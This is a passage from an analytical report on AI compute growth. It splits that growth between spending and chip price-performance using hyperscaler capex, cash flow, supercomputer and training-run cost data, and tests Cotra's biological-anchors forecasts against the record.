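| AI share of capex if chips are 39% of AI capex | 39% | 77% | 79% |

By this estimate AI's share roughly doubled in 2024 and changed little in 2025. The lower row of percentages is probably too high. CFO Dive cites a figure from the research firm Dell'Oro Group that big technology companies spent $180 billion on data centres and related infrastructure, apparently in 2024. That is about 70% of the capex in the table, and it includes data centres unrelated to AI.

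Two other simplifications push the estimates up. Google's and Amazon's own chips are cheap for their computing power, so the hyperscalers' share of spending is smaller than their share of computing power. The hyperscalers also rent some of the buildings that house their chips, and operating leases don't count as capex. An AI share between half and two thirds in 2025 seems most reasonable, with a lot of room for error.

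### The gap between paying and computing

A company pays for a building long before any chip in it runs. At the sites in Epoch AI's 2025 data, reaching 1 GW of capacity took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. Epoch AI expected Fairwater's first phase to start operating in March 2026 and the whole site to be operating by September 2027. It assumes that chips come only about three months before their first use.

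Capex in any year pays for this year's chips and next year's buildings. Suppose servers and networking are 68% of a data centre's cost and construction is 32%, and the company pays for construction one year ahead. If the data centres it opens each year cost 1.7 times as much as the previous year's, construction takes 44% of its capex instead of 32%. If that yearly cost stops rising, the share returns to 32%. A company that slows its expansion sharply can keep adding computing power for a while because the buildings are already there.

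Microsoft may have paid for buildings in 2025 that it then filled with equipment in 2026. Buildings made up 39% of its net asset growth in late 2025, and its capex then shifted toward equipment, though the new accounting rules may be the main cause of that shift.

The accounts can also lag behind deliveries. Microsoft's unpaid bills for property and equipment rose by about $16 billion in the second half of 2025, so its cash capex didn't yet include some equipment that had already arrived. Meanwhile, BTW Media reports that the time from a GPU's delivery to its first use in Microsoft's largest regions fell by nearly half over the company's fiscal 2026. Capex can therefore lead or lag computing power in use by several quarters, which makes it risky to compare their growth over a single year.

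### What hyperscaler capex leaves out

At the end of 2025, buyers outside the five companies owned 29% of the world's AI computing power. They include xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, and specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, and $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee in 2027. If the 2026 figure is right, SpaceX would add about 11% to the hyperscalers' total, though not all of that spending is for AI, since the company also builds rockets and satellites.

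Hyperscaler capex also excludes spending by Chinese buyers, although export controls make this omission smaller than it would otherwise be. Nvidia's China-only H20 accounted for a tenth of world AI chip spending in the last quarter of 2024. Spending by governments and universities is excluded too. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* summarises an Epoch AI study of 500 AI supercomputers in which companies held 80% of the computing power, up from 40% in 2019, and governments and universities held most of the rest.

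The 71% share is based on who owns the chips, but the hyperscalers rent much of their computing power to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The figure counts only chips that Epoch AI can assign to an owner, measured in H100e.

Hyperscalers also acquire computing power that never appears in their capex. Meta owns 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald isn't sure that even the 20% will appear in Meta's reported capex. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed another $152 billion to leases that had not yet started and to other obligations. As partners do more of the building, capex understates the growth in computing power these companies control.

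The rising share has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. The hyperscalers' share of the world's computing power rose from 63% to 71% in seven quarters, so their stock grew about 7% a year faster than the world's. Their spending therefore probably grew a little faster than everyone else's, and applying their growth rate to the whole market would slightly overstate the growth in total spending.

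### Capex and the split

Capex figures don't show how much computing power a dollar buys, so splitting growth between spending and price-performance also requires a separate estimate of compute additions. Using total capex as the spending term gives a misleading answer for the early years. Compute additions grew 11.9-fold between 2023 and 2025, while capex grew about threefold, which would make spending's share of the growth 44% in log terms. Using nominal chip spending instead gives 68%. The 24-point difference comes from companies moving money from other uses to AI. Total capex doesn't capture that shift, so the split would wrongly attribute its effect to better chips.

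The two methods agree when AI's share of capex is stable. In 2025, capex grew 66% and compute additions grew 3.1-fold, which implies that spending accounted for 45% of the growth in additions. The calculation from chip sales in nominal dollars gives the same share. This agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because the share of capex spent on buildings could easily have changed that year. The TPU estimates also draw partly on capex, so the two methods are not fully independent.

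The four companies' capex grew 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that additions to AI compute are growing 2.5-fold a year. Together, these figures put spending's share of the growth in 2026 at about two thirds. This is a little below the 70% to 84% range from Nvidia's revenue, but growth in total capex will understate growth in AI spending if AI's share of capex is rising again, as Microsoft's figures suggest. On both measures, spending contributed more than better chips in 2026.

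### Capex against operating cash flow

How long spending can keep contributing at this rate depends on who pays for it. Epoch AI fitted trends to the five companies' results from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 and found cash capex growing about 70% a year, against 23% for operating cash flow, the cash a company's business brings in before any investment. If these trends continue, capex would overtake operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The estimate ranges from the second to the fourth quarter depending on where the fit starts, and adjusting for seasonal swings delays it by about a quarter.

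The results since then are close to this projection. Over the first nine months of 2026, the four largest companies generated $498 billion of operating cash flow, almost exactly what they spent on cash capex. A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. In the third quarter alone, their capex exceeded their operating cash flow. Free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) was about minus $45 billion for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta combined. Microsoft's was $18.6 billion, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

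Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative sooner than Epoch AI's company trends implied, which was early 2027 for Alphabet and late 2027 for Meta. One quarter can be misleading, since Alphabet's results included a European Commission fine and a stock of TPUs that it plans to sell.

The companies have already turned to other sources of funding. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks a year earlier. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, the five companies issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in those nine months, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027.

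At the pace of the first nine months, the four largest companies' cash capex and operating cash flow would each be about $660 billion a year. If capex keeps growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%, the shortfall would be about $310 billion after one year and $910 billion after two. Lenders and shareholders could plausibly cover the first shortfall, given what Goldman Sachs expects, but the second is more than twice that.

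The money could last longer than this. All five companies remain profitable, and their cash flow could grow faster if AI revenue does. Bank of America forecasts hyperscaler capex of $1,163 billion and a shortfall of $163 billion for 2027, according to LaC News24. If both figures cover the same companies, operating cash flow would be about $1 trillion, which implies growth much faster than 23%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." A case study of Anthropic, published by Epoch AI in August 2026, also concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth at the leading AI developers.

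If the companies limited capex to their cash flow, capex growth would fall to around 23% a year. With price-performance improving at its 49% trend, additions of computing power would then grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Additions of AI chips could grow somewhat faster for a time if the chips took a larger share of the budget. Analysts don't expect such a slowdown soon. S&P Global (2026) reports a consensus forecast that the five companies will account for 52% of S&P 500 companies' capex by 2028, up from 30% in 2025 and 13% in 2020.

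Oracle is the exception. At its investor day in October, Oracle (2026) said its capex would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029, and promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new funding through fiscal 2030. It had just spent $28.5 billion in a quarter when its operating cash flow was $23 billion, including $11.4 billion in customer prepayments.

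## Evidence from single clusters, AI developers and training runs

Company accounts show what firms spent but not how much computing power they got for it. Researchers have estimated both figures for single clusters and training runs, so these estimates can be used to check the global split, in which spending accounted for 65% of the growth in additions of computing power between 2023 and 2025. The check isn't fully independent, because many of the cost estimates rely on Epoch AI's chip prices.

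### Leading AI supercomputers

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled data on 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each system had AI chips on a single campus and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They found systems through automated Google searches, company announcements and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners enter voluntarily. They estimate that the data covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about 43% of Meta's chips, but under 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's systems.

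The table gives yearly growth rates fitted to the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten by peak 16-bit speed when they started operating. A separate column covers company-owned systems.

| | All leading systems | Company-owned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | ×2.54 | ×2.69 |
| Number of chips | ×1.60 | ×1.82 |
| Performance per chip | ×1.60 | ×1.50 |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | ×1.92 | ×2.06 |
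| Power | ×1.95 | ×2.16 |
| Performance per dollar | ×1.36 | ×1.33 |

Dividing performance growth by cost growth gives a price-performance gain of 1.32-fold a year, slightly below the 1.36-fold that Pilz and colleagues fitted directly. Their 90% interval, 1.29 to 1.42, includes both. Price-performance improved more slowly than performance per chip because hardware cost per chip rose about 20% a year.

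Few owners publish what a system cost, and most that do are public bodies. Where the cost was not published, Pilz and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the number of chips by the latest known chip price, then by 1.64 for the rest of the server, 1.23 for networking and 0.85 for a bulk discount. They think a single estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Their growth rate would also be wrong if real discounts or overheads changed over time.

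The cost estimate for xAI's Colossus, the largest system in the data, looks about right. Pilz and colleagues put its hardware at $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 a chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Colossus's 2024 capital spending at $6 billion and estimates that about 167,000 chips were running at the end of that year, or $36,000 a chip. That spending may include buildings.

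The split between spending and cheaper computing power can vary widely depending on which two systems are compared. Meta's leading cluster in June 2024 had 24,576 H100s and cost about $900 million. Nine months later, Colossus had eight times the performance and cost eight times as much. Both used the same generation of chips, so spending accounted for nearly all of the growth.

Colossus had 57 times the performance of Summit, the US government supercomputer that led in 2019, at 35 times the cost. Price-performance improved only 1.6-fold in almost six years, or about 9% a year. But Summit was unusually cheap. Pilz and colleagues cite a report implying that its owner, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, got close to a 50% discount on the GPUs.

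### The record for the largest data centre

Computing power at the largest single site has grown faster since the period Pilz and colleagues studied. Epoch AI finds that the record for one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

| Date | Site | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 200,000 |
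| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |

By November 2026 the most powerful AI cluster was Colossus 2, owned by xAI's successor SpaceXAI, with about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Pilz and colleagues had projected about 500,000 for June 2026, counted in 16-bit operations, by extending their trends from Colossus.

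Epoch AI's record series doesn't include costs. If price-performance in 8-bit operations improved about 40% a year, as it has across all chip purchases since 2023, spending on the largest site would have grown about 2.3-fold a year and accounted for 72% of the growth in compute.

Individual sites differ widely from this average. New Carlisle set its record in December 2025 with about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon pays $4,000 per chip, which puts their total cost at $2.8 billion. The 200,000 Nvidia chips in Colossus 1 would have cost about $5.6 billion at the 2024 price of $28,000 each. New Carlisle had more than twice the computing power of Colossus 1 for half the chip spending, so spending's share of the growth between these two records was negative. Valuing the Trainium2 chips at a market price would narrow the gap.

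### OpenAI's power and computing power

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has disclosed its total capacity over several years, in gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to H100 equivalents.

| End of year | Power (GW) | Computing power (H100e) | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643 |
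| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Electrical power roughly tripled each year, while computing power grew about 4-fold a year, or 17-fold in total. Computing power per watt therefore improved about 1.33-fold a year. The power figures are rounded, which affects the early ones most. If the true values were between 0.15 and 0.25 GW for the 0.2 GW figure, and between 0.55 and 0.65 GW for the 0.6 GW figure, power grew between 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold in 2024.

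Epoch AI modeled the improvement per watt because OpenAI disclosed only its power. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix, after a delay for installation. It divides the added power among chip models based on the server power drawn per chip, which is 1,275 watts for an H100 and 1,833 watts for a GB200. A GB200 has 2.53 times the H100's peak 8-bit rate, so its peak rate per watt is about 1.76 times as high.

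Efficiency per watt depends on a chip's design, while efficiency per dollar also depends on what the seller charges, so chips with similar efficiency per watt can differ greatly in efficiency per dollar. Based on the figures in Epoch AI's model, Trainium2 delivers about 10% more 8-bit computing power per watt than the H100, but about 4.3 times as much per dollar at the price Amazon pays.

Over longer periods, performance per watt and performance per dollar have improved at similar rates. Pilz and colleagues found yearly gains of 1.34-fold per watt and 1.36-fold per dollar for the mostly Nvidia systems in the supercomputer data. This fits Epoch AI's finding that chip prices per watt have barely changed. If that also held for OpenAI's suppliers, OpenAI's power capacity would have grown at about the same rate as their spending on its hardware.

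OpenAI's cloud bills are a more direct measure of spending, because it rents nearly all its computing power. The bills rose 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. If its computing power grew smoothly between the year-end figures, the average over 2025 was about 4.2 times the average over 2024. The price OpenAI paid for an hour of one H100e would then have fallen from about $3.60 to $2.10.

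The first of those prices looks too high, since Epoch AI reports that one-year H100 rentals fell to a little over $2 an hour during 2024. OpenAI may have had more computing power that year than its power figure implies, or its bills may have covered other services. Epoch AI instead uses the bills and rental prices to estimate that OpenAI had 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million a year later. By that estimate, average computing power grew about 3.8-fold.

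The other large developers' computing power also grew faster than the world's. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 6.1 million at the end of 2025, a 4.2-fold increase, while the world's stock tripled. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because Epoch AI had to guess how much of each parent company's computing power went to its lab.

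### What a training run costs

A cluster's purchase price is much higher than the cost of one training run on it, because the owner can use the chips for years. A run's amortised cost covers only the part of the hardware's life that the run uses up. At Epoch AI's amortisation charge of 24% a year for servers and networking, a 90-day run on all of the $7 billion Colossus cluster would have an amortised hardware cost of about $410 million. A run twice as long on the same chips would cost twice as much.

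*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the amortised hardware and energy cost of leading models' final training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. It counted a model as leading if, at release, it was among the ten that had used the most computing power. Using cloud rental prices instead gave a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year. Leaving out models trained on TPUs, whose cost is harder to estimate, raised the rate to about 3-fold.

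Later estimates of growth in training costs are higher. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) implies 2.8-fold growth a year, and Epoch AI estimated 3.5-fold in November 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. If the 3.5-fold and 5-fold trends cover the same models and period, computing power per dollar grew about 1.4-fold a year.

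The cost of the most expensive single run has grown more slowly than the 3.5-fold trend. Cottier and colleagues found that the most expensive publicly announced runs as of 2024 were OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, shows that the record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars. That is about 2-fold a year over those 40 months.

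Part of the gap between 2-fold and 3.5-fold probably exists because the starting point, GPT-4, was itself a record. Missing data may explain another part, as Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some models. Developers have disclosed little about their recent models, so an unlisted run may have cost more than any on the chart.

These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI also estimated the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, including staff and experiments. Hardware made up 47% to 67% of the total, research staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%.

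Final runs are also a small part of a developer's research computing. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on computing power for research and development in 2025, half of its total compute spending, according to Epoch AI. A $400 million run would be about 5% of that, although this compares an amortised cost with cloud bills, which include the provider's profit. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments.

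### Why a run's budget and world chip purchases can grow at different rates

The amortised cost of a training run can rise faster than the price of the cluster because developers train for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Combined with the 1.9-fold annual growth in the cost of leading clusters, this would raise the cost of a run about 2.7-fold a year, even if every run used a whole cluster. Pilz and colleagues attribute the gap between their 1.9-fold figure and the 2.4-fold figure of Cottier and colleagues partly to rising staff costs, but the 2.4-fold figure covers only hardware and energy, and longer training is enough to explain the gap.

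Developers can also vary how much of a cluster they use for one run. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. Meta, for example, had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training its leading models, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000. A developer with this much spare capacity can make its next run several times larger without buying more chips.

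A developer's share of the world's computing power can change as well. OpenAI's computing power equalled about 6% of all H100e sold by the end of 2024 and about 9% a year later. World spending on chips grew 1.6-fold in 2025, while OpenAI's cloud bill grew 2.4-fold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

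Developers' rising share of the world's computing power and longer training runs can add only a limited amount of extra growth. In a scenario from Epoch AI, the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and expand a third faster than the world total. They would double their share in about 2.5 years and hold around 80% after five, and could then grow little faster than world supply. Epoch AI also expects training runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, and leading models would reach that length around 2027 on current trends. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in the cost of a run would fall from 3.5-fold a year to 2.5-fold.

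The cost of a single training run can also grow more slowly than total spending on AI chips. Worldwide spending on the chips grew about 2.2-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, slightly faster than the record cost of a single run has grown since GPT-4. Buyers put much of the extra money into experiments and into running models for users.

### How the smaller units compare with the global split

The table gives spending's log share for each case with data on both parts of the growth. OpenAI's share is a range because there are two estimates of its computing power.

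| | Growth in compute per year | Growth in spending per year | Spending's log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading supercomputers, 2019 to March 2025 | ×2.5 | ×1.9 | 70% |
| Leading company-owned supercomputers, same period | ×2.7 | ×2.1 | 73% |
| OpenAI's cloud computing, 2024 to 2025 | ×3.8 to ×4.2 | ×2.4 | 61% to 65% |
| Training runs of leading language models | ×5 | ×3.5 | 78% |

All of these shares are fairly close to the global 65%, or 69% with the GB300 counted at its 8-bit rate. Spending's share is highest for training runs, at 78%, but this is the weakest comparison because some of the extra computing power came from longer training, which has no counterpart in chip sales.

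The OpenAI figure is better compared with the installed stock, where spending's share was 65%, than with worldwide additions in 2025, where it was 43%. A cloud bill covers all the chips a company uses in a given year, including older ones.

The supercomputer data is of little use for 2025 because it ends in March, before Blackwell chips made up most purchases. H100s and H200s account for 77% of its computing power, so it misses most of the improvement in price-performance that came with Blackwell. It also includes few of Google's and Amazon's own chips, whose growing share of purchases raised the world average price-performance in 2025. Both gaps raise the estimated share of compute growth that came from spending.

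Looking only at the largest systems creates a further bias, because a company can set a record by putting chips on one site that it would otherwise have spread across several. The largest cluster then costs more even if total spending stays the same. Companies may now be doing the reverse for some runs. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google and OpenAI had already trained models across several supercomputers, which allows a run to grow without any single site setting a record.

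Growth estimates also depend on the start date. Pilz and colleagues found several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, but left them out because they had too little data for those years. Including them would probably have lowered the estimated growth in the number of chips and, because more chips cost more, in spending.

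## Cotra's spending and hardware assumptions against the record

Cotra (2020) forecast spending and price-performance separately in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, so each forecast can be tested on its own against the growth in AI compute since 2022. She dated the draft July 2020 and called it a work in progress.

### How budgets become training compute

Cotra's estimate of the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms was a probability distribution from about 10^24 to 10^50. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay series on her model, breaks the compute that a project could afford each year into three factors that multiply:

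affordable training compute = dollars spent on the largest run × FLOP per dollar × gain from algorithms since 2020

Multiplying the first two factors gives physical compute, and the algorithmic gain converts that into effective compute. Each factor grows exponentially and then levels off. Cotra's FLOP per dollar counts the computation a chip does over its whole life, and she assumed that chips run at about a third of their peak speed.

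| Input | Cotra's central value |
|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years |
| Highest FLOP per dollar the model allows | 10^24 |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Time for that cost to double after 2025 | about 2 years |
| Ceiling on that cost | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Growth of that GDP | 3% a year |

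All amounts are in 2020 dollars. In 2025 the largest training run would have a budget of $1 billion and get 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, for a total of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. In 2030 the largest run's budget would be 5.7 times as large and each dollar would buy four times as much compute, for a total of about 9 × 10^27 FLOP.

### Her reasons

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes her reasons for choosing a 2.5-year halving time as a compromise. FLOP per dollar had doubled every 3 to 4 years between 2008 and 2018, and she thought this slower trend probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But Moore's law, with a doubling every year or two, had held for much longer and through several changes of technology. An adviser had also told her that Nvidia's new A100 was a large improvement on the V100.

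Cotra also listed where the gains could come from. Better transistors would give a factor of about 3 over 20 years, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of about 6. Once designs stopped changing so quickly, manufacturers could gain a factor of 2 each from spreading research costs over more chips, charging less, and producing at larger scale. Together these make a factor of 144 over 20 years, or a doubling every 2.8 years.

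Cotra thought several companies were excited enough about deep learning to pay a few hundred million dollars for a training run that earned little. Reaching $1 billion in 2025 meant doubling the budget about every six months from the roughly $1 million spent on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system. She considered this pace consistent with recent growth and with the resources of companies such as Google.

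For the years after 2025, Cotra worked backwards from what a company could pay for a transformative model. Large technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and could perhaps borrow 10% to 50% of their market values, which were close to $1 trillion. She guessed that by 2040 one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project. If the whole project cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computing for its final training run, that computing could cost about $100 billion.

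Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes a doubling every 2.26 years, which Cotra rounded to two. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, uses 2.5 years in a comparison that Cotra reviewed. Two years fits Cotra's argument better because growth in her model slows as spending approaches the ceiling, so the first doublings have to be faster than the average. If the slowdown follows a logistic curve, an initial doubling time of two years gives about $120 billion in 2040, while 2.5 years gives only $55 billion. The choice matters little here because annual growth is 1.41-fold with two years and 1.32-fold with 2.5 years.

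The 1% ceiling is based on two government megaprojects, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Hadshar quotes Cotra's figures for their total cost as a share of one year's US GDP, about 1.7% for the Manhattan Project and 3.6% for the peak years of Apollo. The 3% growth rate is close to the US average over recent decades.

### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra raised her starting value for FLOP per dollar almost tenfold. She had used the V100 as her reference chip, but the A100 gave 2 to 3 times as many FLOP per dollar. She had also used public rental prices, but thought big companies paid 2 to 3 times less. Chips were running at about half their peak speed by then, up from a third. Multiplying 2.5 by 2.5 by 1.5 gives 9.4, which moves the 2025 value from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. She left the halving time for the cost of computing at 2.5 years.

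She changed her spending assumption less, and in the other direction. After a fall in technology shares, she thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was "a little less likely" than it had seemed in 2020. The revision also moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, mostly for reasons unrelated to prices or budgets.

### Rival forecasts from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Hadshar converted their answers on chip prices and on the largest AI experiment into inputs for Cotra's model. Each question had answers from 31 or 32 superforecasters.

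The forecasters' median prediction was that the cost of the largest training run would double every 8.4 years, with a range of 6.7 to 11.2 years, and that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years. Many forecasters started from the cost of current projects and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra started from what companies could afford. Some teams argued that training costs had stayed around $10 million for years, that text data was running out and that technology companies were cutting budgets.

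### Growth rates

The table gives growth per year. The XPT ranges run from the superforecasters' most conservative inputs to their most aggressive.

| | Cotra (2020) | XPT superforecasters (2022) | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | ×1.32 | ×1.18 (1.10 to 1.31) | ×1.40 to ×1.49 (chips bought, 2023–2025) |
| Cost of the largest run, 2020 to 2025 | ×4 | no forecast | about ×2.2 (GPT-3 to GPT-4) |
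| Cost of the largest run after 2025 | ×1.41 | ×1.09 (1.06 to 1.11) | about ×2 (March 2023 to July 2026) |
| World spending on AI chips | no forecast | no forecast | ×2.2 (2023–2025) |

Cotra's assumed rate of price-performance improvement was close but slightly low. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, used a similar 1.3-fold yearly gain when he told Fortune (2024) that training costs were tripling every year while compute quadrupled. Buyers' switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips explains most of the faster growth since 2023.

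The commenter on her draft had argued that a price halving time of 2.5 years was too fast. He or she expected prices to keep halving every 3 to 4 years, or more slowly as chips approached physical limits, and gave an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. A reader replied that AI-specific chips, better networking and less precise arithmetic would make computing for AI cheaper faster than computing in general, at least for some years. So far, that has happened. But three years of fast improvement don't settle a disagreement about the next fifty, and the gains from less precise arithmetic can't be repeated indefinitely.

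Another reader noted that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, much faster than the world economy grows. If better chips depend on ever more expensive factories, improvements in price-performance will eventually slow for lack of money. Another reply pointed out that factory output has grown along with cost.

Cotra's growth rate for spending was too high before 2025 and looks too low since. The GPT-3 to GPT-4 figure is rough because the two cost estimates, $4.6 million for GPT-3 from an XPT team and $40 million for GPT-4 from Epoch AI, may use different methods. The fourfold rate also reflects the low cost of AlphaStar, her starting point. She thought an undisclosed run costing at least $80 million was likely by the end of 2021. From there, reaching $1 billion in 2025 would have required spending to grow only about twofold a year.

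Cotra's inputs imply that spending, rather than cheaper computing power, would account for 83% of the growth in compute from 2020 to 2025, measured in logs, and 56% afterwards. For all chips bought between 2023 and 2025, the actual share was 65%.

### FLOP per dollar of an H100 and a GB300

Comparing levels requires each chip's lifetime FLOP per dollar. Cotra treated 8-bit arithmetic as a future gain over 16-bit, so 16-bit speed is the right comparison for her forecast. The H100 performs about 1 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and the GB300 about 2.5 × 10^15.

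In the central case, each chip runs for four years at an average of half its peak speed, including idle time. The chip accounts for half the total cost of the data centre, as in Epoch AI's cost model. An H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 therefore costs $52,000 with its share of everything else, and performs 6.3 × 10^22 operations over its life, or 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Prices rose about 24% between 2020 and 2025, so this is 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP per 2020 dollar. The same calculation for a GB300 at $43,000 gives 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP per 2020 dollar.

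| FLOP per 2020 dollar | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years, a third of peak, chip 39% of total cost | 5.9 × 10^17 | 9.0 × 10^17 |
| 4 years, half of peak, chip 50% of total cost | 1.5 × 10^18 | 2.3 × 10^18 |
| 6 years, half of peak, chip 50% of total cost | 2.3 × 10^18 | 3.5 × 10^18 |

Every value is above Cotra's 2020 forecast of 4 × 10^17 and below her revised 3.8 × 10^18. In the central case, the original forecast is too low by a factor of 4 to 6 and the revised one too high by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about a tenth to the cost of either chip, which hardly changes the comparison. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would double the figures and bring the GB300 above the revised forecast.

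Rental prices lead to a similar estimate. An H100 rented at $2 an hour and running at half its peak speed delivers 9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 1.1 × 10^18 in 2020 dollars. Owning the chip gives about 1.4 times as much. Cotra's revision assumed that big companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, which may be why its estimate was too high.

Leaving servers, buildings and idle time out of the comparison favours the higher forecast and can reverse the result. If the chip were the only cost, an H100 running at full speed for four years would deliver 6 × 10^18 FLOP per 2020 dollar, well above the revised forecast. In 2023 Hadshar concluded from an Epoch AI estimate that both the XPT forecast and Cotra's were already inaccurate, and that Cotra's 2022 value was bound to prove the more accurate of the two.

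### One run's budget and the world's chip purchases

Cotra forecast the budget of a single training run, while most of the evidence on spending concerns worldwide chip purchases. Buyers spent $196 billion on AI chips in 2025. A $1 billion run would equal about half a percent of that, and her model doesn't cover the rest. Her spending forecast therefore can't be judged against the data-centre boom as a whole.

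The price of a cluster is also a poor match for Cotra's spending figures, because her price for FLOP spreads the cost of a chip over its whole life. *Report on frontier model training* instead defines the cost of a model as the purchase price of all the hardware plus running costs while the developer creates it. By that definition, any run on xAI's $7 billion Colossus would have cost several times $1 billion by early 2025.

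The fairest comparison for Cotra's budget is the amortised cost of the most expensive known training run. That cost had reached roughly $400 million in 2023 dollars by July 2026, or about $340 million in 2020 dollars. Cotra's path would have reached $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion by then, 4 to 5 times as much. Her conservative forecast of $300 million for 2025 was much closer.

A developer may have done a more expensive run without disclosing it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024 and up to $10 billion within two years. He didn't say what that cost included. Cotra expected the largest runs to go unreleased and to cost 2 to 8 times as much as the published ones. A run 4 or 5 times as expensive would close the gap.

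The gap also depends on whether Cotra's number means what developers spend or what they could spend, because several could have afforded the run she projected, even if none of them made it. If Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100e were all GB300s bought at their 2025 price, the servers and networking would have cost about $35 billion, and a 90-day run on the whole cluster would use up about $2.1 billion of that. This is around $1.7 billion in 2020 dollars, which matches Cotra's path. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, a billion-dollar run would take about 2.5% of a year's spending.

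AI companies seem to have put more of their money into work other than final training runs than Cotra expected. She assumed that the final run would take between a tenth and a half of a project's total cost, but a $400 million run would be about a twentieth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2025, before counting staff. She was also too cautious about total budgets. She expected one company to be able to put hundreds of billions of dollars into a transformative model by 2040, and Amazon alone plans $220 billion of capex for 2026, though much of it is not for AI and none of it is for a single model. Her forecast for one run was closer to the truth than either of these assumptions because the two errors partly offset each other.

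The H100 and the GB300 are fairer tests of Cotra's price-performance assumption than an average over all GPUs, because they are the chips that leading developers buy. The mismatch matters less here because a developer training one model and a company running many pay similar prices.

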